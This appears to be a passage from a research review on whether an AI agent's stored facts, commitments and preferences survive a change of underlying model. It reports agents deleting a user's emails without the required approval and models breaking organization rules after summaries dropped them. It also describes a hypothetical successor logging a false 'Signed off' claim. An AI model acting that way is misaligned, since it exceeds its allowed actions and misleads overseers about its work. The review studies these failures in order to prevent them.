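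A fixed program, not a language model, made the choices in the two tool tests, so 0.21 doesn't measure how readily a real model would follow an outdated note. TEPA also needs correct keys, and its score fell to 0.777 when the software gave 20% of the evidence a wrong key. A note such as "billing migration likely done by March" has no obvious key, and software might not recognize that a later message about a failed test payment contradicts it.

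### Outdated answers with the evidence at hand

A model can use an outdated fact even when it has also been given the newer one. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long conversations, along with all the evidence it needed. Judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of its 36 failures, the model had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Those 16 make up 44% of the failures but only 5% of the questions, and the count is an upper limit because human reviewers classified fewer errors this way.

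These errors accounted for 10 of 14 failures on questions that combined several sessions and 2 of 8 on questions about one updated fact, so most of them didn't involve a single fact that had changed.

Fan and colleagues then built a harder test of 322 questions, many of them about values that depend on other values. For example, if a research project needs more data labels, it may also need more people to label them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only 14.9% right when given the whole conversation. With StateMem, a memory system that marks replaced entries and flags others that depend on them, it got 36.3%. The largest gain came from marking replaced entries, which raised the score from 17.4% to 29.8%. The same step raised Qwen-3.5-9B's score only from 15.5% to 17.1%, so the benefit of these marks may depend on the model that writes and reads them.

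*STALE* (2026) also found that models could recognize an outdated memory and still not act on the new information. Questions that assumed the old fact easily misled them. If an account manager asks the office agent "Which 4.2 feature should we use?", the agent may answer as if the company were still on 4.2.

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues replaced the model partway through, so their studies show the damage that changed facts can do without an upgrade. After an upgrade, the new model has different built-in knowledge, so it might notice that some notes are outdated and wrongly doubt some that are current.

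### Dates and order

Labels that show the order of facts help when the memory store holds both the old fact and the new one. In *MoM* (2026), such labels raised the share of correct answers to simple questions from 71% to 94% and cut outdated answers from 37.5% to 6.3%. The labels can't show that a note is outdated if nobody recorded the change.

Generally preferring recent entries works poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' test on changed facts, this approach scored 0.510, lower than keeping every entry. An old entry can be the only correct one on its subject.

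Dates don't necessarily prompt an agent to check, either. In one of Nakayashiki's experiments, each note included the date of its latest source record, which showed that some sources were newer than the notes. The dates made little difference to which notes the models checked. A one-sentence instruction to prioritize notes that state a limit worked much better, increasing the share of decisions that followed the current record by 89 points, about as much as showing the models the right record. However, the outdated limit in that test applied to the most tempting choice, so the instruction led the models to the right note. In another store, it might lead them to limits that are still valid.

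The agent also needs today's date to judge the age of a note, but supplying it can change a few answers to unrelated questions. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the prompts of six open models, on questions whose answers didn't depend on it. A typical change between two dates from 2024 to 2026 switched 6.6% of the answers between right and wrong. The switches mostly canceled out, so average accuracy moved by only about 2 points. They are still a reason to use the same date when comparing two models on an old store, but not to withhold the date from the agent.

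### Expiry and links to sources

When a note reaches its expiry date, the agent should check it again rather than discard it, since it may still be true. The right expiry period depends on how likely the fact is to change. If a fact has a constant chance *c* of changing each month, the probability that it is still true after *n* months is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. After six months, that probability is 53% for a fact with a 10% monthly chance of change and 94% for one with a 1% chance. A single expiry period for the whole store would therefore be too long for software versions or too short for the names of company officers.

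Checking a note when its source changes is often better than waiting for a set date. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a large software project in which outdated documents misled agents at least twice. In one case, an agent followed a description of a game's combat system that used data fields the developers had already replaced. A script now runs at the start of each session and warns the agent if code has changed without a matching update to the document. *PACMI* (2026) follows provenance links, so when new evidence replaces a fact, the system also treats the notes that depend on it as doubtful. Both approaches work only if the predecessor recorded where its information came from.

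Old values should stay in an archive after a correction, because the correction may be wrong. *MoM* tested this by introducing a false update and later withdrawing it without repeating the original fact. A system that kept replaced values restored the right one every time, while a system that deleted them never could. Graphiti also kept the old value but had no operation to reactivate it. If a successor model wrongly changed version 4.2 to 4.0, its operator would need both the archive and a way to restore from it.

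### Checking before use

For public facts, checking directly is the best-supported approach, as YUL's results show. But the source must be current, and DeepSeek twice consulted an outdated search index for Java packages. In another run, it found the correct latest version of a database connector, 26.7.0, but still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". The check must also look for the right version. YUL looks up the latest release, not the one a particular project needs.

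A better version of the library note would be: "The billing project used version 4.2 on March 3, 2026, according to its requirements file. The registry listed 4.2 as the latest release that day." A successor with any cutoff could tell which sentence describes the company's choice, which describes the public release, and where to check each.

Private facts often have no registry to check against. In *The State of Agent Memory*, Bronsdon (2026) recalls an agent that reported a vendor's approval as still pending a week after Bronsdon had granted it. No registry could have corrected that note, so the agent needed to ask Bronsdon.

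## Whether earlier plans and commitments keep their meaning

The approval that Bronsdon's agent misreported is a commitment, and commitments are harder to carry over than facts. A successor can look up a library's version number. But a permission exists only because someone with the authority to give it did so, for certain actions, perhaps with exceptions and an end date. Notes often include only the instruction, so the successor has to guess the rest and may have no outside source to check its guess against.

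### The rule about client emails

Suppose the head of sales wrote to the office agent in January: "Until the new contracts are signed, show me any email you write to a client before it goes out. Automatic receipts are fine." The predecessor saved this as "No client emails without sign-off".

| Part of the commitment | Original message | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | Head of sales | Missing |
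| Who approves emails | Head of sales | Missing |
| What it covers | Each email the agent writes to a client | "Client emails" |
| Exceptions | Automatic receipts | Missing |
| When it ends | When the new contracts are signed | Missing |

In April, a client pays an invoice and the agent has to decide whether to send an automatic receipt. The original message allows it, but the note seems to forbid it. Later, an account manager asks the agent to send a client the price list that the head of sales approved for another client in February. The original message requires approval for each email, so the agent needs a new one. A successor with only the note could reasonably decide that the February approval still counts.

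The successor also can't tell whether the line records a user's rule or the predecessor's own habit. The predecessor might have written it after one typo, without anyone asking. The successor may drop a habit that no longer helps, but if the line is a rule, only the head of sales or someone with more authority can lift it.

The predecessor had to fill the same gaps whenever it read the note in a later session. But people at the company had seen how it filled them and could correct it or get used to it. They haven't seen how the successor will fill them.

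### The plan to finish in March

The head of finance wrote "we hope" about finishing the billing migration by March, and the predecessor turned that hope into a forecast by recording it as "Billing migration likely done by March". If the successor tells a client that billing will move by March, it turns the forecast into a promise that nobody at the company made.

The note also leaves open what counts as done. The migration could be finished when the test payments clear, when the first real invoice goes out or when the company shuts down the old system. "By March" could mean before March begins or before it ends.

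Small differences in how a model interprets "likely" can change what it does. Suppose asking about the migration takes five minutes and correcting an invoice from the wrong system takes an hour. The agent should skip the question only if the chance that the migration is unfinished is below 5/60, or about 8%. A model that reads "likely finished" as 95% would send the invoice, while one that reads it as 80% would ask first.

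A successor can depart from the original agreement because a summary left out part of it, because the successor reads the remaining words differently, or because it fills the gaps with different default behavior.

### Conditions that summaries leave out

The best-known case of a lost condition didn't involve a change of model. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her inbox without asking for confirmation (Goldman, 2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Yue's instruction, which Willison reproduces, was to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to".

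The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox filled the context window, so the software replaced the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said the summary left out the instruction. This is the most likely explanation, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had tried to delete all the agent's instructions to be proactive and wasn't sure whether any remained.

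Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had lost the instruction to get approval in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the instruction survived (8%). Losing the instruction therefore accounted for most of the sessions with deletions, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction after compaction.

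Wang and colleagues also tested 15 other conditions, such as a requirement to show drafts before sending them. Most tests placed one condition at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the conditions. They kept instructions about how to carry out a task least often. Putting "This is an important constraint" in front of a condition helped in most cases, but on one set of tasks it raised the best summarizer's rate only from 24% to 38%.

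The loss is smaller in real coding sessions, but the pattern is similar. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) identified 269 instructions in 44 sessions between people and Claude Code. Summaries of the sessions kept 81% of the instructions. They dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover what it is building from its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

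The difference between 17% and 81% probably comes from both the material and the models. Wang and colleagues mostly used open models to summarize, and they often inserted their conditions into unrelated histories, while the users in the coding sessions gave instructions about the work at hand.

Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. The first summary left out an average of 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, although the prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. The loss also varied widely with the model writing the summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

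These studies measure compaction during a session, but a model may record standing rules more reliably when it writes notes for future sessions. The studies also count each condition as kept or lost, so they may understate how much of a commitment disappears. For example, a summary that preserved "no client emails without sign-off" but dropped the exception for receipts could count as a success.

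### Different readings of the same words

Anthropic's advice to developers suggests that its models differ in how far they extend an instruction. In *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7*, Huryn (2026) quotes Anthropic's migration guide, according to which Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally" and "will not silently generalize". Anthropic had already told developers that its Claude 4 models follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, so users who liked a model to go "above and beyond" might have to ask for it.

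If the office agent's predecessor generalized more freely, it might have also applied the rule about client emails to chat messages and to companies that hadn't yet signed a contract. A more literal successor would apply it only to emails and only to existing clients. The rule would cover less than before, even though its wording hadn't changed.

An instruction can also have a stronger effect on a newer model. Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 says the model checks its own work without a reminder, and it advises developers to remove old instructions to double-check because they now cause excessive checking. But a note such as "verify every invoice twice" may have compensated for the predecessor's carelessness, or the head of finance may have required it. The successor could safely ignore it only in the first case.

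Models also differ in how they treat words that express uncertainty. In Kwon's tests, the word "probably" kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 from acting on a false note but didn't always stop GPT-4o-mini. The two models come from different companies, so the result doesn't show how much two successive versions of one model would differ in how they read a note like "likely done by March".

Research on prompts moved between models gives indirect evidence. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a prompt tuned for one model was less suitable for another, a problem called model drifting. It also cites a finding that the best prompt templates don't carry over even within one model family. The recent results are mixed:

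- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned system prompts among 11 models that had to judge how one statement relates to another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points compared with each model's usual prompt, but about 10% of individual answers changed.
- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model helped another in 31 of 49 cases, hurt it in 16 and made no difference in two. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the other seven worse.
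- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes prompts cut to the minimum that still worked for one model. The one for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models, and prompts generally transferred worse when they were shorter.

The last result is the most relevant to terse notes, since a phrase that is enough for the model that wrote it may not be enough for another. But these studies measure performance on tasks with right answers. A drop in accuracy may mean that the new model understood the prompt but needed different help, so it isn't direct evidence that two models would disagree about what a promise covers.

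### Different behavior where the note is silent

When a rule is missing, what a model does depends on its default behavior. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) asked seven models to do things that an organization might forbid, such as emailing a document to an outside lawyer or spending more than $100. With no rule in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took these actions in 33% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 63%. With the rule in the prompt, none of the seven models took them. Models that all follow a rule they can see would therefore break it at very different rates if a summary dropped it.

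The loss matters most for rules that are specific to one organization. Compaction raised violations of those rules by 50 percentage points. Models often follow general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, without being told to, and compaction raised violations of those by 6 points. The rule about client emails is specific to one organization, and without it, nothing about an ordinary email to a client would make a model hesitate.

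Chen also varied which model wrote the summary and which model acted on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 trials for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek V4 Flash acting | GLM-5.1 acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

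Whether a model followed the rule depended most on which model had written the summary. All three models did well with GLM-5.1's summaries, which usually preserved the rule, and GLM-5.1 did badly with the other two models' summaries. But DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 trials with its own summaries, compared with 5 of 15 for Claude. If Claude replaced DeepSeek, it would break the lost rule less often. If DeepSeek replaced Claude, an agent that had seemed careful could start sending unapproved emails.

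Defaults also change between versions of one company's model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 hands work to other agents more readily than earlier models. It also observed that, at high effort settings, Claude Fable 5.2 started extra agents to review its own work on tasks where Claude Fable 5.1 didn't. A predecessor that never delegated might write "prepare the March invoices" without any guidance on delegation. If its successor delegates the task, the other agents may not receive the rule about sign-off.

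### When a habit starts to look like a rule

Keeping the original record would show whether the head of sales ever made the rule. But the record also shows how the predecessor worked, and the successor may copy it. In *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), one model began a series of linked tasks, such as buying products that had to fit together, and a second model finished it. Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After it inherited the smaller model's full history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model picked up the larger one's habits in the same way.

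Choi and colleagues measured the change in each habit as

shift = (*v*(after inheriting) − *v*(own history)) / (*v*(predecessor) − *v*(own history))

Here *v* is how often a behavior occurs, such as mentioning the budget. A shift of 0 means the new model behaved as it would have with its own history, and 1 means it matched its predecessor. When the history was summarized or the old model's reasoning was removed, fewer habits moved more than halfway toward the predecessor's level.

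Neither the record nor a summary establishes what the users wanted. If the record shows the predecessor asking for approval 40 times, the successor may keep asking even though nobody required it. If the predecessor often skipped a required check, the successor may skip it too. A summary makes imitation less likely, but it can turn a habit into an instruction by writing it down as "always ask before emailing clients".

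Whether the full history or summaries work better also depends on the relative strength of the two models. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from Qwen3.5-4B, it completed an average of 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, it completed 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with summaries. An operator upgrading to a much stronger model therefore has a reason to keep the old transcripts for checking commitments without loading them all into the new model's context.

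### Why the change is easy to miss

After an upgrade, the agent starts normally and opens the same files. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* notes that "nothing raises a migration error". A wrong version number may eventually crash a program, but an email sent without approval can be harder to notice because it looks like any other email.

The agent's explanations may not reveal the change either. Suppose the successor reviews its own draft, sends it and records "Signed off under the client email rule". Someone reading the log might conclude that the agent had followed the rule.

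Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem too, because an agent that ignores a restriction can still finish the task, sometimes faster. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, forcing Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to summarize more often barely changed their scores, even though the summaries were losing rules.

### The closest published test

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether commitments survive a change of model, in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. They then gave each model 96 multiple-choice dilemmas from 12 regulated fields, with the relevant rules in the prompt.

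The researchers first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then presented the dilemma, and finally challenged its choice. They ran each dilemma five times and repeated the whole test in new sessions to measure chance variation. Another model judged the results.

| Model | Followed the rules | Change when repeated | Effect of the description and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
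| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +0.2 points | +1.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | −0.8 points | +5.8 points |

All three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking them about their intentions would have revealed no difference. In practice, Gemma followed the rules slightly more often, by 3.3 points over GLM and 2.5 over DeepSeek. The difference from DeepSeek is barely distinguishable from chance, and Kang and colleagues didn't correct for making several comparisons. The more striking difference is that the same description and memories clearly changed Gemma's behavior but had no measurable effect on the other two models.

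GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, which Kang and colleagues count as a successful handover. But the paper compares overall rates, and two models can break the same number of rules in different situations. A company that switched from one to the other might still find the new model sending client emails that the old one would have held back.

The test also leaves out the hardest part of inheriting a commitment, which is interpreting another model's notes. The researchers wrote the memories, and every dilemma had answers marked as correct in advance. The test therefore measures whether models obey a clear rule under pressure, but not whether they agree on what an unclear rule covers.

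### A paired test of inherited commitments

There seems to be no published study that gives an old model and its replacement the same inherited commitments and compares what they do with borderline requests. An operator could run such a test before an upgrade:

1. Select the commitments in the predecessor's real store, and ask the people who made them what they meant.
2. Write several borderline requests for each one. For the email rule, these might involve an automatic receipt, a chat message to a client, an email to a company that hasn't signed yet, and a text that the head of sales approved two months ago. Add a few clear requests that both models should handle in the same way.
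3. Give both models the same store, tools and requests in a simulated mailbox, and run each request at least ten times with each model.
4. Record whether the agent sends the email, asks somebody or refuses, and judge it by its actions rather than its explanation.

The repeated runs are necessary because one model can also act differently from run to run. Let *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) be the probabilities that the old and new models take action *a*. Two runs, one from each model, differ with probability 1 − Σ*p*(*a*)*q*(*a*). Subtracting the average disagreement between two runs of the same model leaves the part due to the change of model:

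excess disagreement = ½ Σ (*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*))²

Suppose the old model asks for approval 90% of the time and otherwise sends the email, while the new one asks 40% of the time. A run of the old model and a run of the new one disagree 58% of the time. Two runs of the old model disagree 18% of the time and two runs of the new one 48%, an average of 33%. Disagreement between the models is therefore 25 percentage points higher than the average disagreement within them. With only ten runs per request, this estimate would be rough, so the operator should look for patterns across many requests.

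Two more versions of the test would help find the cause of a disagreement. In one, the models receive no note, which shows their defaults. In the other, they receive the original message instead of the note. If the models agree when they see the original message but not when they see the note, the conditions missing from the note probably caused the disagreement. If they still disagree when they see the original message, they are interpreting it differently or giving it different weight.

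A difference between the two models isn't necessarily a fault. The successor may be the one that does what the head of sales wanted, so the first step is to ask the people involved.

### Keeping the terms of a commitment

Telling the successor to stay consistent probably won't be enough. Kang and colleagues added an instruction saying that the agent's underlying system had changed but its identity and values had not. This instruction made no clear difference to any of the three models.

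Storing commitments outside the summary works better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any conditions into a separate list. The list preserved more than 90% of the conditions, and agents chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time with it, versus about 54% without it. Chen's method reinserts each rule after every summary, which adds about 47 tokens, and it eliminated violations in the main test. In a memory store, the short list of standing rules that an agent loads at the start of each session could serve the same purpose, preferably as a read-only file.

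Such a list preserves only what is written in it, so it should include the terms of each instruction as well as the instruction itself. The email rule could read: "Head of sales, January 12: show me each email you write to a client before sending it. Automatic receipts are exempt. Ends when the new contracts are signed." If the source of an old note is gone, the successor should ask the head of sales once and save the answer. For actions that are hard to undo, the company could also enforce the rule in software, for example by blocking emails to clients until the head of sales approves them. The rule would then not depend on how a model reads it.

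## Whether learned preferences and an agent's character survive the change

A learned preference can be harder to check than an explicit rule, because the user may never have put it into words. If a rule about client emails is unclear, the successor can ask the head of sales what it meant. An unstated preference is recorded as the predecessor's guess about why the user reacted a certain way. The successor then applies that guess to its own replies, which may differ from its predecessor's in length, tone and caution.

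### How a reaction becomes a rule

Suppose an account manager asks the office agent, then running on the predecessor model, whether a client has paid. The agent sends four paragraphs on the client's payment history, and the manager writes back, "Just yes or no, please." After a similar exchange a week later, the agent saves the note "User likes short answers". The note leaves out that both complaints were about quick payment questions, and how annoyed the manager was.

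Later summaries can distort the preference further. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food". One summary changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent then suggests ghost pepper wings. This is an illustration, and the researchers didn't measure how often such changes happen.

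They also show that if each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, then *T* rewrites add at most *Tε*. Checking the note against an unaltered log after every *N* rewrites limits the error to roughly *Nε*, provided the check restores the original meaning. A successor that consolidates an old store adds another rewrite.

There is direct evidence that preferences lose their context. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) found that memory systems often dropped the personal context of a preference and stored it as a general instruction. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes a simulated user who, in a personal conversation, asked for one task at a time. The agent's memory file listed this as a general rule. In a later test set at work, the same user wanted the agent to organize several topics, but three of the four models still insisted on one at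 a time.

### Why the same note can make replies too short or too long

The length of a "short" reply depends on which model reads the note. If a model normally writes *d* characters and the note makes it cut a share *c*, the reply has *d*(1 − *c*) characters. Suppose the predecessor cut its usual 1,500 characters by 60%, and the account manager was happy with the resulting 600. A successor that normally writes 800 characters and makes the same cut would write 320, perhaps leaving out a warning the manager needed. A successor that normally writes 1,500 but cuts only 10% would write 1,350, and the manager would have to complain again.

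Models can differ widely in how strongly they respond to the same self-description. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models received the same new description of themselves, which told them to be direct and avoid excessive caveats. GPT-4o-mini's average reply fell from 1,580 characters to 508, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell only from 1,726 to 1,530. Their replies were similar in length before the change, so nearly all of the difference in final length came from how they responded to the description.

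A model can also be told a preference and still not follow it. In one condition, Li and colleagues told four recent models which setting the user wanted. The models nearly always selected it, but for five settings, including terse replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of the replies matched the setting well, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. One model selected the hidden-reasoning setting and then added a section headed "Why that day" with three reasons.

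### Different models with the same stored preferences

Several benchmarks keep the stored preferences fixed and change only the model that reads them. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same user profiles and asked them to write formal messages, for example to a tax official or a loan officer. Each profile included five style preferences, such as a humorous tone, bold formatting or a nickname. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. The table shows how often four of the models applied the preferences.

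| Model | Suitable preferences | Unsuitable preferences | Unsuitable preferences, when told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

These models applied suitable preferences about equally often, and all ten could recall every preference when asked. A test of whether a new model remembers and uses the profile would have found almost no difference between them. But a company that replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro would have seen unsuitable jokes and emojis about twice as often. With the instruction to be selective, GPT-5.2 produced them more often than Gemini 3 Pro, so an operator may need to change the instructions that accompany the memory even if the memory is fine.

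Newer models still often misjudge when a preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which suited the preference. The models applied it in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the pairs and wrote two suitable answers in only 3.6% to 18.3%. *PairPref* excluded pairs in which a model hedged by offering an answer for each possibility, so that kind of caution earned no credit.

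In one pair, a user who drank only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose from four prepared replies, it picked the urn coffee. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. A multiple-choice test before an upgrade could therefore make the new model look more sensible than it is. Stricter instructions also improved the models' choices more than they improved their written answers.

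A preference can affect what an agent does as well as how it writes. Dabas and colleagues gave eight models memories about a user's personal life, such as a habit of skimming novels, and then a professional task. In one case, the agent had to merge a large product catalog, and the risk was that it would choose a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one. The models changed 38% to 83% of the important settings for the worse when given such memories, compared with 5% to 12% when given neutral ones.

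These rates are a worst case, because the researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke the error in GPT-5.2. The difference between models matters more for an upgrade. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios, so that the memories no longer shared key terms with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. After a change of model, a memory such as "User likes short answers" could start to affect how carefully the agent checks an invoice, even if it never did before.

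### Learning the preferences again

An operator who has kept the raw history can let the successor work out the preferences itself. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on real Amazon reviews. Each model read a user's full history and predicted how many stars out of five the user would give another product. For books, GPT-5 was wrong by an average of 0.33 stars, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.67.

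Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reviews more like the user's own than GPT-5 did, with a word-overlap score of 0.162 compared with 0.132. So a change of model could make an agent better at judging what a user likes but worse at imitating how that user writes.

The models' errors were more similar when they used organized notes. With A-Mem, which links related notes, the errors were 0.34 stars for GPT-5, 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 did just as well with the full history, but Claude Sonnet 4's error fell by nearly half, so raw history isn't the best source of preferences for every model. The main comparison gave each of these 2025 models the same raw history, so it doesn't test how a successor would use a profile it inherited.

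Li and colleagues tested whether newer models could identify how users want an agent to work with them, such as how much to explain and whether to ask before acting. Four simulated users, based on characters from two television comedies, each took part in 99 sessions over an imaginary four months. They showed their preferences only through their reactions. The agent then had to choose the right setting for each preference, at work and in personal life.

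Without memory, the models chose correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Accuracy rose to 59.2% when the models read a memory file in full, but stayed at about 50% with three systems that searched for relevant memories. In a sample the researchers inspected, the file gave the models an applicable preference in 60 of 111 cases, while the search systems did so in only 7 of 334. The searches mostly returned what had happened in earlier sessions and left out how the user had felt about it.

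When a model doesn't see a user's preference, it uses its default behavior, which suits some users better than others. When run without memory, Qwen3.8-27B made choices that matched 67.9% of one user's preferences, while HY4-Preview's matched 47.6%. A user may believe that an agent has learned their preferences when the model's default behavior just happens to suit them. Replacing the model would then end the match, even if every note survived. An operator can check for this before the upgrade by running the old model without its memory.

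### Preference notes written by another model

*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an inherited profile. Like the studies of factual memory, it pairs different writer models with different readers. Five models summarized users' preferences from their past choices. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B then each used the summaries to predict what the users would choose next, such as a film or a chatbot's reply. The table averages the correct predictions over four groups of tasks.

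| Model that wrote the summary | Qwen2.5-7B reading | GPT-OSS-20B reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| AlignXplore | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| AlignXplore+ | 73.6% | 75.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B did worst with its own summaries. Both readers did best with summaries from AlignXplore+, an 8-billion-parameter model the researchers trained to write them. Changing the writer moved a reader's score by about 7 points, while changing the reader moved the score for a given writer by at most 2.4 points. For predicting choices, then, the quality of the old summary matters more than whether the new model wrote it.

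The ability to predict a person's choices carries over to a new model more easily than the behavior that fits those choices, though. The new model may correctly predict that the account manager would pick the shorter of two replies and still write a long one.

In *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model summarized each user's earlier choices, and eight other models used the summaries to explain scientific topics at the right level for that user. GPT-4o then compared each explanation with one the same model had written without the summary. The summaries improved DeepSeek-R1's explanations, which won 74.5% of the comparisons, but made the smallest Llama model's much worse, and those won only 18.8%.

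The researchers then trained the small model to write summaries that led to better replies. All eight readers benefited from these summaries, winning between 59.6% and 81.5% of the comparisons. The summaries also shrank from an average of 536 tokens to 53, but short summaries from the untrained model worked no better than its long ones, so brevity doesn't explain the gain. This result supports Letta's idea of training models to write memory for other models. The trained summaries helped much less on a role-playing test in which users' earlier choices revealed little about them, with an average win rate of 52.6%.

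### Recording a preference so that a new model can apply it

A better note about the account manager would be: "When asked whether an invoice is paid, answer yes or no first. The manager asked for this on March 3 and March 10. Keep any warnings. This doesn't cover client reports." This note describes the reply the manager wants, so the successor doesn't have to know how long its predecessor's replies were. The dates also give the successor a way to find the original messages.

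An operator can check an existing note by giving both models the same few requests, with and without the note. If the new model's replies are too short even without the note, its defaults have changed and the note may no longer be necessary. If they become too short only with the note, the new model responds to it more strongly than the old one did, and the wording needs to change. The user should judge the replies, because the old model may also have misunderstood the preference.

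### Restoring an agent's description of itself

Some agents also keep a description of their own character, such as an instruction to be careful and admit uncertainty. Tallam divides what shapes an agent into five layers: the model's original training, its later training in how to behave, its self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights while it is in use. Replacing the model changes the first two and leaves the self-description and memory in place. Tallam's experiments instead kept the model and changed the text around it.

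In the first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini began with a description of a careful agent. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive one and let the agent save memories of conversations with a team that valued speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's advice on five difficult workplace decisions from 1 to 7, with higher scores for a more decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration:

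(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A ratio of 0 would mean that the agent had returned to its starting point, and a ratio of 1 would mean that restoring the description had made no difference. About two thirds of the change remained. But the team had asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so an agent that stayed decisive was partly following a stored preference. Tallam also didn't test an agent that had the same conversations without the edit, so the result can't show that the edited description itself had a lasting effect.

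The second experiment, in April 2026, used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten security and operations problems, with three runs of each. This time the memory consisted of 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance, all unrelated to the problems or to anyone's preferences. Tallam turned each reply into a vector and measured drift as 1 minus its cosine similarity to the original reply's vector, so a drift of 0 means no change in meaning.

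| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini: drift | GPT-4o-mini: characters | Claude Haiku 4.5: drift | Claude Haiku 4.5: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edited description | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edited description and 50 items | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Original description restored, 50 items kept | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

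Neither model returned to its starting point. Tallam divided the drift after the restoration by the drift just before it, and the ratio averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A second measure, which counts changed characters, gave 0.92 and 0.95, but it is sensitive to reply length.

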